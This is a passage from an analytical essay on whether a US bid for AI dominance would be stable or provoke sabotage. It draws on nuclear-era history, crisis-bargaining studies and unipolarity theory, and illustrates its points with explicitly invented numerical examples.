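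Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) puts more weight on sharing. It proposes a group of countries, led by the United States and its allies, that would regulate their own most advanced AI and spread the benefits of safe systems widely, especially to countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also keep outsiders from undercutting these rules, mainly by controlling chips. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. That programme helped to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, but India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a reactor that Canada and the United States had helped it to build for peaceful purposes.

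Aschenbrenner would wait until America was clearly going to win, then have his coalition offer China peaceful benefits in return for giving up its own superintelligence project. He hopes this would prevent a last-minute attempt at sabotage.

These offers would probably appeal most to countries such as Brazil or Indonesia, which are unlikely to build superintelligence themselves and would gain from cheap access to it. They would appeal less to China and Russia, which have the most to lose from American military superiority and are best able to sabotage the project.

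### The Baruch Plan

The United States has made an offer of this kind before. In June 1946, while it was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

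Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. Neither government was willing to go first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while America still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm without knowing what the Soviets were building. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

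Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb and may never have meant to accept any plan, though the failure of Baruch's plan does not prove that better terms would have failed too. Still, Baruch offered to give up the American nuclear monopoly eventually, whereas the entente would keep its military superiority and share only the benefits. Beijing therefore has less reason to trust the entente's offer than Moscow had to trust Baruch's.

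### What could make the promise credible

A promise to share faces the commitment problem, because the winner would have to keep it after it no longer needed to. Aschenbrenner's timing makes this worse, because by the time America is clearly winning, China has little left to bargain with except the threat of a desperate attack. Gwern also asks who the "you" in such plans is, since the president who made the promise might be out of office when the time came to keep it.

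Suppose a rival expects to lose 30 if it chooses sabotage. If it accepts the deal, it gains if America keeps its promise and loses if America breaks it. The rival prefers the deal only if it thinks America is likely enough to keep its promise, and the last column of the table shows the probability required. The figures are again invented.

| Offer | Gain if America keeps the promise | Loss if America breaks it | Trust needed |
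|---|---|---|---|
| A share of the benefits | 20 | 100 | 58% |
| A larger share | 50 | 100 | 47% |
| The original share, with safeguards | 20 | 50 | 29% |

If America more than doubled the gift it promises China, that would help less than halving the damage China would suffer from a broken promise. Advocates who want to reassure China should therefore spend less effort on describing future abundance and more on what China would still have if America cheated.

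One such safeguard is to put chips and power plants on Chinese soil, where they would be much harder to take back than access to an AI model in an American data centre. That access is a weak guarantee, because the owner can cut it off. But the chips and power plants would also let China run a recursion of its own, so Washington would want inspectors or built-in limits on their use. American policy is currently moving the other way, tightening limits even on rented chips.

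America could also promise not to undermine rivals' nuclear deterrents and let inspectors check that it keeps its word, though inspectors would find new sensors and interceptors more easily than new software.

Joint control would go further. Several governments, including China's, could each hold a key that the most powerful systems need to run. A treaty alone would be weaker because a country can withdraw from it, as the United States did from the 1972 treaty on missile defences after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The current administration would probably reject joint control, since Kratsios has dismissed international governance of AI as "a globalist scheme of control".

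Any of these safeguards would have to be in place before the lead became decisive, while China could still retaliate if America backed out. They would also take away much of the freedom to act that makes dominance attractive. America could still have better AI and a richer economy than China, but it could not dictate terms.

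## Does nuclear superiority show that dominance pays?

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and for more than a decade afterwards it had far more of them than the Soviet Union. This lead is the best precedent for advocates of AI dominance, but it supports them only if it won concessions. In that case, a lead in AI might justify some risk.

### The monopoly of 1945 to 1949

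In September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London hoping the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing. Over the next four years, Moscow tightened its control over Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but those aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after Western aircraft had supplied the city for almost a year.

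The American nuclear monopoly may have had less visible effects. Stalin did not shoot down the planes supplying Berlin, and West European governments were more willing to stand up to him with American protection. The Soviet withdrawal from northern Iran in 1946 is the likeliest case of an actual concession. Truman later claimed to have sent an ultimatum, but historians have found no trace of one.

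One reason for these meagre results is that the United States had few bombs. The stockpile held 9 in 1946, about 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949, according to declassified figures. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed the planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people, in a country that had lost about 27 million in the Second World War, and to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

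This also helps to explain why Moscow did not attack during the monopoly. In the attack test, *L* was tolerable because a few dozen bombs could not destroy the Soviet Union, *s* was close to zero because no Soviet bomber could reach the American plants and return, and *C* was another world war. Soviet scientists, helped by spies, were also already building a bomb. China's position today differs on at least two of these points, since it can reach American data centres and may expect a far greater loss.

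The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. General Groves had thought it might take the Soviets up to 20 years. American officials had overestimated their lead, which should worry anyone whose plan depends on knowing how far behind China is in AI.

American nuclear superiority was greatest after the monopoly had ended. By 1962 the United States had about 25,500 warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300. Lieber and Press (2006), in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, argue that the United States drew "immense strategic benefits" from its superiority in the 1950s and early 1960s, especially in crises over Berlin. They use "primacy" to mean the ability to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike.

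### Two studies with opposite answers

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has made the main statistical case that nuclear superiority helps states win crises. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. Neither side wants a nuclear war, but each can let the danger grow until the other gives way. He argues that the state with the larger arsenal should win more often because it would suffer less in such a war and can therefore tolerate more danger.

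He tested this on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, from the Korean War to the India-Pakistan stand-off that began in 2001. His regression controlled for other possible causes of victory, such as stronger conventional forces, a secure second strike and higher stakes. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, reports on 52 pairings of rivals. The superior state was over ten times more likely than the inferior one to achieve its basic goals.

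Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached nearly the opposite conclusion and, as CNAS (2014) pointed out, did so in the same journal issue. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), they call nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". Compellence means forcing another state to change what it is doing, rather than deterring it from acting. They collected more than 200 threats of force made between 1918 and 2001. Threats by states with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for states without them.

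They explain this by arguing that a threat to compel is more believable if the challenger could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both, because they would ruin a disputed province rather than capture it, and a government that used them over a border or a fishing ground would become an outcast.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counted.

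| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 52 pairings from 20 crises | More than 200 threats |
| States involved | Both have nuclear weapons | Any states, including before 1945 |
| Comparison | Larger arsenal against smaller | Nuclear weapons against none |
| Success | A state achieves its basic goals | The target gives in to a demand |

Suppose a state with a small nuclear arsenal demands a city from a state with a large one, is refused, and drops the matter. Kroenig counts this as a victory for the superior state, which kept its city. Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failed threat by a nuclear-armed state. Both descriptions are right, so their findings can appear to conflict even when they largely agree about what happened. Kroenig's result is partly about states defending what they already have. A bid for dominance is an attempt to make others accept something new,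 so Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases are the closer match.

Even in a single famous crisis, it is hard to judge who won and whether nuclear superiority was the reason. In 1962 Khrushchev removed his missiles from Cuba, but Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey. The United States also had overwhelming conventional forces in the Caribbean. Twenty years later six of Kennedy's senior advisers wrote that nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor, though by then several of them were campaigning against reliance on nuclear weapons.

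The statistics are also more fragile than "ten times" suggests. Kroenig's data include each pair of rivals twice, once from each side, so an American victory over the Soviet Union appears again as a Soviet defeat without adding new evidence. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reran the analysis and found the result "extremely unrobust" because it depended heavily on the coding of the variables and the choice of statistical model. They found better support for the value of an assured second strike, which is a reason to protect one's own forces rather than to outbuild a rival's.

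A different weakness of Sechser and Fuhrmann's comparison is strategic selection. Governments choose when to threaten, and their targets can give in before anyone makes a threat. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that both camps have drawn unwarranted conclusions, mainly because most studies do not deal adequately with this problem. Suppose that two states each have 100 disputes, and only one state has nuclear weapons. Sixty of the nuclear state's rivals are frightened enough to concede before it makes a threat. It threatens the 40 most stubborn, and 20 per cent of those, or 8, give in. The other state gets 25 concessions without a threat and makes 75 threats, of which 32 per cent, or 24, succeed. A smaller share of the nuclear state's threats succeed, but it wins 68 disputes to the other's 49.

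Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for selection, and their result held. But nobody can observe quiet concessions directly, so any correction rests on assumptions. In their later book chapter, *Nuclear Coercion and Nuclear Skepticism* (2017), they admit that scholars still lack consensus. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), by Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, gives a plausible reason: nuclear crises work in different ways, so results depend on which cases a researcher picks.

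I think the skeptics of nuclear superiority have the stronger case. Superiority may help a state get somewhat better outcomes, but nobody in this literature has shown that it let one nuclear power dictate terms to another.

### Why superiority may lose its meaning

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that nuclear superiority stops mattering once each side can destroy the other, because a state that would lose its own cities gains nothing from being able to destroy the enemy's cities twice. The outcome of a crisis then depends on how much each side cares about the dispute and how much danger it will accept.

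Kroenig's own account of a crisis shows when Jervis is right. Suppose a state gains *V* if its rival backs down, loses *C* in a nuclear war, and gets 0 if it backs down itself. It will stand firm as long as the chance of war is below *V*/(*V* + *C*). The figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | *V* and *C* for America | *V* and *C* for the Soviet Union | Risk America accepts | Risk the Soviet Union accepts |
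|---|---|---|---|---|
| America would suffer far less | 10, 20 | 10, 100 | 33% | 9% |
| Each can destroy the other | 10, 90 | 10, 100 | 10% | 9% |
| The same, but Moscow cares more | 10, 90 | 15, 100 | 10% | 13% |

Superiority is a great advantage in the first row and almost worthless in the second. In the third, a modest difference in what the two sides care about outweighs it. Charles Glaser made a related criticism in his introduction to a roundtable on Kroenig's book for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international history and security. Kroenig's argument rests partly on counting the cities and people each side would lose. Glaser thought this argument failed to answer the long-standing case against superiority under mutual assured destruction.

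Henry Kissinger put the sceptical view more bluntly in 1974, when he asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" He later blamed the remark on fatigue. Tom Sauer quotes it in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007) and argues that one accurate, invulnerable weapon is enough to deter, because no foreseeable American interest would be worth losing a major city.

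In the same exchange of letters, Jeffrey Lantis points out that the United States had complete nuclear superiority over Iraq, Iran and North Korea but could not stop them from defying it. Before the 2003 invasion, Saddam Hussein was "very confident" that the Americans would not dare to attack. Jervis's argument doesn't explain this defiance, since none of these countries could have destroyed an American city, but Sechser and Fuhrmann's does, since few people believed that the United States would use nuclear weapons on them.

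### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

A missile shield makes a first strike more tempting. It also gives the other side a reason to build more missiles to get through it, and both sides can spend heavily and end up no safer. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each of them to two defended sites with at most 100 interceptors at each. Two years later they cut this to one site each. The Soviets defended Moscow, while the Americans built a site in North Dakota and soon closed it.

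The United States responded to Moscow's missile defences by aiming more warheads at them. *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (Blair and Chen, 2006) reports that in 1991 the US war plan still aimed 69 warheads at a single radar north of the city that guided the interceptors. A few dozen extra warheads were cheaper than the system they were meant to defeat.

Many Americans never liked relying on mutual assured destruction. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, the strategist Donald Brennan coined the acronym MAD as an insult. He thought that technology and politics might make mutual destruction inevitable for a time, but that the government should look for ways out. George W. Bush agreed, calling mutual assured destruction a "grim premise", and took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

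Ivan Safranchuk, a Russian nuclear analyst, thinks such a departure was to be expected. In *Beyond MAD*, Safranchuk (2006) describes mutual assured destruction as a strategy of necessity that no elected government could persuade its voters to accept as a choice. In his account, the Soviet Union had forced the Americans to accept it, and the treaties only formalized this. This is a serious problem for MAIM, because the 1972 treaty ratified a vulnerability that neither side could escape, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues ask an American government to preserve one that it might hope to remove.

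### How hard Washington tried to escape

Jervis's theory implies that two states with secure arsenals should stop competing over them, but the superpowers kept competing. Brendan Green tries to explain why in *The Revolution that Failed*. According to Sarkar's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Green argues that the theory sets strict conditions for a stalemate and then predicts more stability than nuclear rivals have shown.

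In a 2015 study, Green and Austin Long had argued that American intelligence secretly put great effort into finding Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, the weapons that were supposed to make retaliation certain, and often succeeded. Two years later they argued that Soviet leaders in the late Cold War doubted that their forces would survive. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* places both studies in a wider body of research finding that states constantly try to cancel out their rivals' nuclear advantages.

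Historians still dispute whether Washington wanted a disarming first strike. Lieber and Press think it did, and cite decades of more accurate missiles, stealthier bombers and submarines sent to trail Soviet ones. Blair and Chen disagree. American planners had orders to be able to destroy 70 to 90 per cent of Soviet targets, including nuclear forces. That goal was aggressive, but meeting it would still have left the Soviets enough weapons to devastate the United States. The planners could not have met even that goal after absorbing a Soviet attack, so they planned to fire before Soviet warheads landed, which can look like a plan to disarm the Soviet Union.

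The two accounts are closer than they sound. American officials wanted much more than the ability to retaliate, but they did not expect to escape retaliation altogether. They kept seeking a nuclear advantage, which shows that they thought it was worth having and is some evidence that it was. That evidence is weaker because the armed services and their contractors also had budgets to protect.

### Could the United States have disarmed Russia in 2006?

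By 2006 the Soviet Union was gone and its arsenal was decaying. Lieber and Press (2006) ran a computer model of a surprise American attack on Russia and found that the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian long-range bomber base, submarine and land-based missile. In *The End of MAD?*, they concluded that the United States was on the verge of nuclear primacy.

Lieber and Press modelled the attack with standard unclassified formulas. They aimed the most accurate American weapons at the hardest targets and the fastest at the Russian forces that could react most quickly. They assigned at least one submarine-launched warhead or stealthy cruise missile to each Russian weapon system, to give Moscow almost no warning. In the model, the attack still succeeded when they assumed that American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate, or only 70 per cent reliable, or that Russian silos were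 50 per cent harder.

In such a model, the chance of success depends heavily on the number of warheads. Suppose there are 150 missile silos and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. With three warheads per silo, the chance of destroying all 150 is (1 − 0.2³)¹⁵⁰, or about 30 per cent. With five, it is about 95 per cent. But this calculation treats every failure as independent. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that Russia detects the attack and launches in time, extra warheads cannot raise the chance of success above 80 per cent.

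The result therefore depends on surprise. Lieber and Press assumed that Russia was at its ordinary peacetime readiness, with all nine of its missile submarines usually in port, its mobile missiles in their bases and a gap in its radar coverage towards the Pacific. Russian submarines were making about two patrols a year, down from 60 in 1990. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian forces, replied that they were not so ill prepared, according to CISAC, his research centre at Stanford. Blair and Chen thought it reasonable to assume that Russia could not launch in time, but foolhardy for American leaders to rely on that assumption, because the margin was a few minutes at most.

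China's arsenal looked even easier to destroy. It had 18 long-range missiles at fixed sites, stored without fuel or warheads, and fuelling them took about two hours. Lieber and Press expected American primacy over China to last a decade or more.

They also thought a weak missile shield could be useful after a first strike. Interceptors that could stop 20 warheads would be useless against an attack with 1,000, but they might stop all of them if the enemy had only 10 left. Russian and Chinese planners could make the same calculation, which is why American assurances that a small shield was meant for North Korea did not resolve their concerns.

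Safranchuk reports that commentators in Moscow dismissed the finding and argued about why anyone had published it. The former prime minister Yegor Gaidar called it a provocation that would hurt pro-Western Russians. Safranchuk predicted that if Russia ever came to believe in American primacy, it would force the United States back into mutual vulnerability. Sauer, by contrast, expected that neither Russia nor China would bother to take significant countermeasures.

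Safranchuk's prediction has held up better. Russia built new submarines and mobile missiles, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented exotic nuclear weapons as his answer to the American withdrawal from the 1972 treaty. China had perhaps 80 to 130 warheads in total when Sauer wrote. By 2024 the Pentagon estimated that it had more than 600, and China had dug more than 300 new silos. Beijing probably had other reasons to expand, including its plans for Taiwan and its ability to pay for a bigger force. But whatever primacy the United States had over China brought few visible concessions while it lasted, and China has spent heavily to end it.

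### What carries over to AI

Writers on AI often draw parallels with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium because both are scarce inputs that let governments control who can build the technology. The comparison is useful for export controls, but it is little help in judging whether a lead in AI benefits the country that holds it.

The case for dominance looks stronger in one respect for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that when nuclear threats fail, it is because the bomb can't seize territory and the consequences of using it are too severe. Better drones could help seize territory, and a cyberweapon could shut down a port for a day and then restore it. A president could credibly threaten to use such weapons. Subnuclear dominance might therefore win more concessions than nuclear superiority did, though only within the limits set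 by China's own nuclear weapons.

A total edge, one that could defeat China's nuclear forces, would return the dispute to the first row of the brinkmanship table. Jervis's argument would no longer apply, because it assumes that both sides stay vulnerable. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* suggests that AI-assisted research might produce such an edge, partly by making missiles more precise. Even then, the 2006 model is a warning that such a plan would depend heavily on surprise.

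The United States never had a total nuclear advantage and a large arsenal at the same time for long. It had few bombs while it held the monopoly, and by the time it had thousands, the Soviet Union could at least destroy Western European cities. Recursive AI self-improvement might produce a total advantage and large-scale capability together in software, but probably not in weapons that factories have to build.

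AI also differs from the bomb because it can be used to make weapons and much else. Past a certain number, extra warheads add almost nothing, and that plateau allowed a stalemate to settle. Moratto (2026), in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, doubts that a balance of power will produce a plateau in AI. If he is right, a leader could keep finding new advantages, and rivals could never be sure that they had enough. A stockpile of bombs also earns nothing, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries with more chips to outcompete others economically. That is a strong argument for being ahead in AI, even if the lead never frightens anyone.

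How rivals respond depends most on how fast the balance of power changes. American nuclear primacy emerged slowly, so Russia and China had years to respond by building silos and submarines. If China expected an American superintelligence to disarm it within months, it would not have time for a similar buildup, and sabotage would be one of its few remaining options.

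## Is a world with one dominant power stable?

An advocate of dominance could argue that rivals will resist only until the American lead is too large to contest. Political scientists have debated a similar claim since the early 1990s, when the Soviet Union's collapse left the United States as the only great power. They call such a system unipolar.

### Why a large lead might end rivalry

Most scholars at first expected American predominance to be brief. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that it would last and would keep the peace. He thought that no state would be able to challenge the United States in any component of power for many decades. The lead was still vast in 2011. Nuno Monteiro noted that year in *Unrest Assured* that the United States accounted for close to half of the world's military spending, and that its military research budget alone equalled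 80 per cent of China's total defence spending.

Great powers have often fought over which of them would lead. Wohlforth argued that a large enough lead ends this contest, because no other state can base its policy on beating the leader in a war or a long rivalry, and none wants its full hostility. The leader can also calm quarrels between other powers, since everyone knows that the side it backs will win.

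Weaker states have traditionally responded to a strong one by arming and forming alliances against it, which political scientists call balancing. Wohlforth argues that this stops working once the leader is strong enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three weaker states have strengths of 40, 30 and 20, and that an alliance loses 30 per cent of its members' strength to mistrust and duplicated effort. Their combined strength is then 0.7 × 90 = 63. Against a leader with a strength of 60, they can succeed if all three join, but any one of them can ruin the alliance by staying out, and the first to join may face retaliation alone. Against a leader with a strength of 100, they can't succeed even together, so each does better by cooperating with it.

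Geography also helps keep American dominance stable. The great coalitions of the past formed against states in the middle of a continent, such as Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany, whose armies could march into their neighbours. Two oceans separate the United States from the other major powers, whereas a Chinese attempt to match American power would first alarm Japan and India. Wohlforth thought the main danger was that the Americans would lose interest and withdraw from abroad.

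### Whether China's rise has ended American primacy

Stephen Brooks joined Wohlforth in defending the argument in *American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2002), and they expanded it into a book, *World Out of Balance* (2008). In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), they argued that the system was still unipolar, though only partially, because China had come much closer to matching American power than any other state had. Most observers thought the unipolar period was over by then. The United States had failed in Iraq and Afghanistan and been through a financial crisis, China had grown enormously, and Russia had invaded Ukraine.

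A reply published by the Cato Institute argued that a state that dominated the world alone would not need to court India and Japan for help against China, as Washington is doing. It also noted that American officials say they can no longer meet their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once, even with a defence budget approaching $1 trillion. A critic in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), an exchange in Foreign Affairs, added that a country can influence major decisions with enough "good enough" technology, so an American technological lead might not decide a war with China.

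Wohlforth thought preponderance ended rivalry when one state led in every component of power at once. If the United States led in AI by some months, China would still have its factories, shipyards and missiles, so the lead by itself would not produce that kind of preponderance. The United States would have to use AI to gain superiority in everything else.

### Why others expected new powers to rise

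Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the balance of power, expected other great powers to emerge soon and restore the balance. His reasoning, also set out in a collection by Ikenberry, Waltz and colleagues, resembles the commitment problem. A dominant state may act with moderation, but other states can't be sure it always will, so they have reason to prepare. He also thought dominant states weaken themselves by taking on too much abroad.

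Christopher Layne argued in 1993 that economies grow at different rates and that states able to become great powers eventually do so. He expected several great powers by about 2010. In 2006, when the United States still had no equal, he argued that states were already resisting it in milder ways, by building forces that would let them act independently of Washington.

Events have supported Layne's argument about growth more than the idea that states quickly balance against a dominant power. No countries formed a military alliance against the United States in the 1990s, when its lead was greatest. China caught up mainly by getting richer, which took decades. An intelligence recursion could reverse this process, because a rival that waited would fall further behind.

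### The wars of a sole great power

Monteiro accepts that great powers can't fight each other when there is only one, but he argues that unipolarity produces other wars. A small state in dispute with the dominant power can't turn to another superpower for protection, as it could during the Cold War. It may then arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons, or try to change a border while it can, and the dominant power may go to war to stop it. If the dominant power withdraws from the world instead, other states may fight each other. Monteiro concludes that the dominant power has a hard choice between disengagement and frequent conflict.

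His figures cover 1816 to 2011. A great-power year is one year of one great power's existence, so a year with six great powers counts six times. The last row divides his totals by calendar years instead of great-power years.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–89 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Share of those years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
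| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
| Wars per 100 calendar years | 25 | 7 | 18 |

The United States fought four wars in the 22 years after the Cold War, over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those years made up less than a tenth of the country's history but more than a quarter of its time at war.

Wohlforth (2012) replied that by almost any other measure, such as deaths from organised violence or the chance that a given state is at war, the period was the most peaceful on record. He called Monteiro's statistics a "very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". Well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs came from the long campaigns against insurgents in those two countries, and a theory about relations between states does not easily explain such campaigns. But he conceded that his own argument had been incomplete,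 because a large lead keeps other powers at peace only if the leader also chooses to provide security in their regions.

The last row of the table partly supports Wohlforth. Wars involving a great power broke out less often after 1990 than before 1945, and the rate per great power rose so steeply because only one great power was left. Monteiro's measure is still the right one for an American government deciding whether it wants to be that power. Later events also support Monteiro. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came ten years after Wohlforth wrote, and the American attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 fit Monteiro's pattern well, since Iran had no nuclear weapons and no great power would fight for it.

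Monteiro argues that states able to deter the sole power, including every other nuclear-armed state, have little to fear from it. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), he argued that this makes American primacy more durable. China and Russia could tolerate it because their nuclear weapons guaranteed their survival, provided that Washington did not try to hold back their economic growth. A bid for AI dominance would threaten that guarantee of survival, and American chip controls already strain the condition on economic growth.

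### Reaching dominance and holding it

Wohlforth and Monteiro both describe a world in which one state is already far ahead. Monteiro says his theory does not cover how a sole great power might become a global hegemon, by which he means a state that controls how all others behave abroad. Such a state would have something close to a strategic monopoly. Even if Wohlforth is right that a world with one dominant power is stable, an American president can't use his theory to judge how dangerous it would be to get there.

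The events of 1989 to 1991 don't show whether a nuclear power would tolerate an American bid for AI dominance. Wohlforth summed them up as 2 − 1 = 1, because there had been two great powers and one disappeared. The Soviet economy failed and its leaders let Eastern Europe go. Attacking the United States would have solved none of their problems, so in the attack test *s*, the share of the danger that sabotage would remove, was close to zero. An advocate can fairly say that a nuclear power gave up its rank without a war, but it kept its nuclear weapons, its survival was secure, and there was no American project for it to stop.

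States that bid visibly for dominance have met more resistance. Louis XIV and Napoleon both faced coalitions, and Britain's navy kept Napoleon from extending his power far beyond the parts of Europe he controlled. America's distance from other powers would reassure them less during a bid for superintelligence than it did in the 1990s, because oceans don't stop cyberattacks in either direction, and a weapon that could find Chinese submarines would be just as alarming from far away.

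Some invented numbers show how the danger of the passage compares with the benefits of a stable outcome. Suppose that rivalry carries a 1 per cent chance of great-power war each year and dominance only 0.2 per cent, but that the bid itself may start such a war. If *w* is that chance, dominance has to last *T* years to make up for it, where

(0.998/0.99)^*T* = 1/(1 − *w*)

| Chance that the bid starts a war | Years of dominance needed |
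|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
| 20% | 28 |
| 40% | 63 |

This assumes that every bid that avoids war succeeds. If only half do, the figure in the middle row rises from 28 years to 50. American primacy after 1991 lasted between 20 and 35 years, depending on the account.

### Whether AI could make primacy permanent

A bid for dominance is easier to justify the longer the dominance would last, and some advocates hope AI would make it last indefinitely. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that military superiority based on AI would lead to an "eternal 1991". If the leading country's AI improved itself, other countries might never catch up, and the leader could also stop them from building such AI.

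But permanence would give rivals more reason to attack. China could put up with American primacy in the 1990s partly because its leaders expected to outgrow it. Suppose that China loses 5 from each year of subordination and discounts future losses at 3 per cent a year. Thirty years of subordination then amount to a present loss of 98, close to the 100 used in the basic attack test. Permanent subordination amounts to a loss of 5 ÷ 0.03 = 167. The loss if the Americans lose control of the AI stays at 100, so the value of sabotage rises from 20 to 0.5 × (0.3 × 167 + 0.1 × 100), or about 30.

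A dominant power might also decline from within. Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) is a Chinese translation of a Foreign Affairs essay by the historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen of Oxford and Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal. They argue that empires more often exhaust themselves than fall to a challenger, and that a great power can afford any two of a technological lead, worldwide commitments and generous welfare, but hardly all three. The United States paid about $881 billion in interest on its debt in 2024, slightly more than it spent on defence. Superintelligence might ease this limit by making the country much richer. Earlier empires had no comparable source of growth, so their history is a weaker guide to dominance through superintelligence than to a modest lead in AI.

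### Power over nuclear states

No sole great power has ever been able to disarm the others. If AI gave the United States that ability, China and Russia would join Iraq and Serbia in Monteiro's class of states that can't deter it, the class the United States has fought.

Pimpale describes one way this could happen. At present, a defender must spend ten dollars to counter each dollar an attacker spends on missiles. If AI automated most of the design and production work, an interceptor might cost $100,000 while the enemy's missile still cost $1 million. With one interceptor per missile, the defender's costs would have to fall a hundredfold while the enemy's stayed the same. But a rival with AI a few months behind would be automating its own factories by then, so the argument needs a lead that is already very large.

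A state that disarmed its rivals might face no more wars between states. But it would still have to govern, or at least supervise, other countries without their consent. In Iraq and Afghanistan, fighting insurgencies cost the United States far more than defeating the two countries' armies had.

### Concentration of power at home

Advocates usually justify American dominance by saying that the United States is a liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman accept that this would make it a better winner than China or Russia, but they doubt that American democracy would survive the victory, because whoever controlled the AI could stage a coup much more easily. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and an AI would offer the same protection only if it obeyed constitutional principles even against its operators' instructions. Engineers and lawyers would have to work out those principles together, and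 a secret race leaves little time for that or for public debate. If nobody found a way to limit such power, Katzke and Futerman think the best Americans could hope for would be enlightened despotism.

The dominant power might be a private laboratory rather than the government. In *The AI Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, Adam Segal writes that private laboratories increasingly rival states in power and hold most of the knowledge of what frontier models can do. A national project would bring this power under the state, but Forethought warned that it would also leave no rival laboratory to expose abuses.

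This domestic danger also matters for stability abroad. The political scientist John Ikenberry attributes the calm of the 1990s to American leadership working through institutions that other countries accepted. Monteiro objects that this explanation depends on the kind of state that leads and has little to do with the size of its lead. By that reasoning, if winning AI dominance changed the American system of government, allies would lose their reason for trusting it, and the 1990s would be a poor guide to how they would behave.

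### Control instead of balance

In September 2026 Moratto argued that stability in an age of powerful AI will come only from control "of the continuum", which seems to mean the continuous development of the technology. On this view, a negotiated balance like that of the Cold War can't hold. Watts Up With That? reposted the article as *Infinite Friction* (2026), a title that reflects his doubt that competition in AI will ever reach a plateau.

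The same premise, that AI progress has no plateau, also means that a single dominant power's lead is never safe. The leader has to keep accelerating an AI that it may not fully control, or else prevent everyone else from advancing. Wohlforth's leader could relax because others had given up, whereas Moratto's could relax only if it had something close to a monopoly.

Several countries could also share control. Inspectors and joint off-switches like those Hendrycks and colleagues suggest would control the most dangerous part of AI development while leaving several great powers in place. A shared system would be slower to act and easier to cheat than one run by a single government, but China and Russia would have much less reason to attack it while it was being built.
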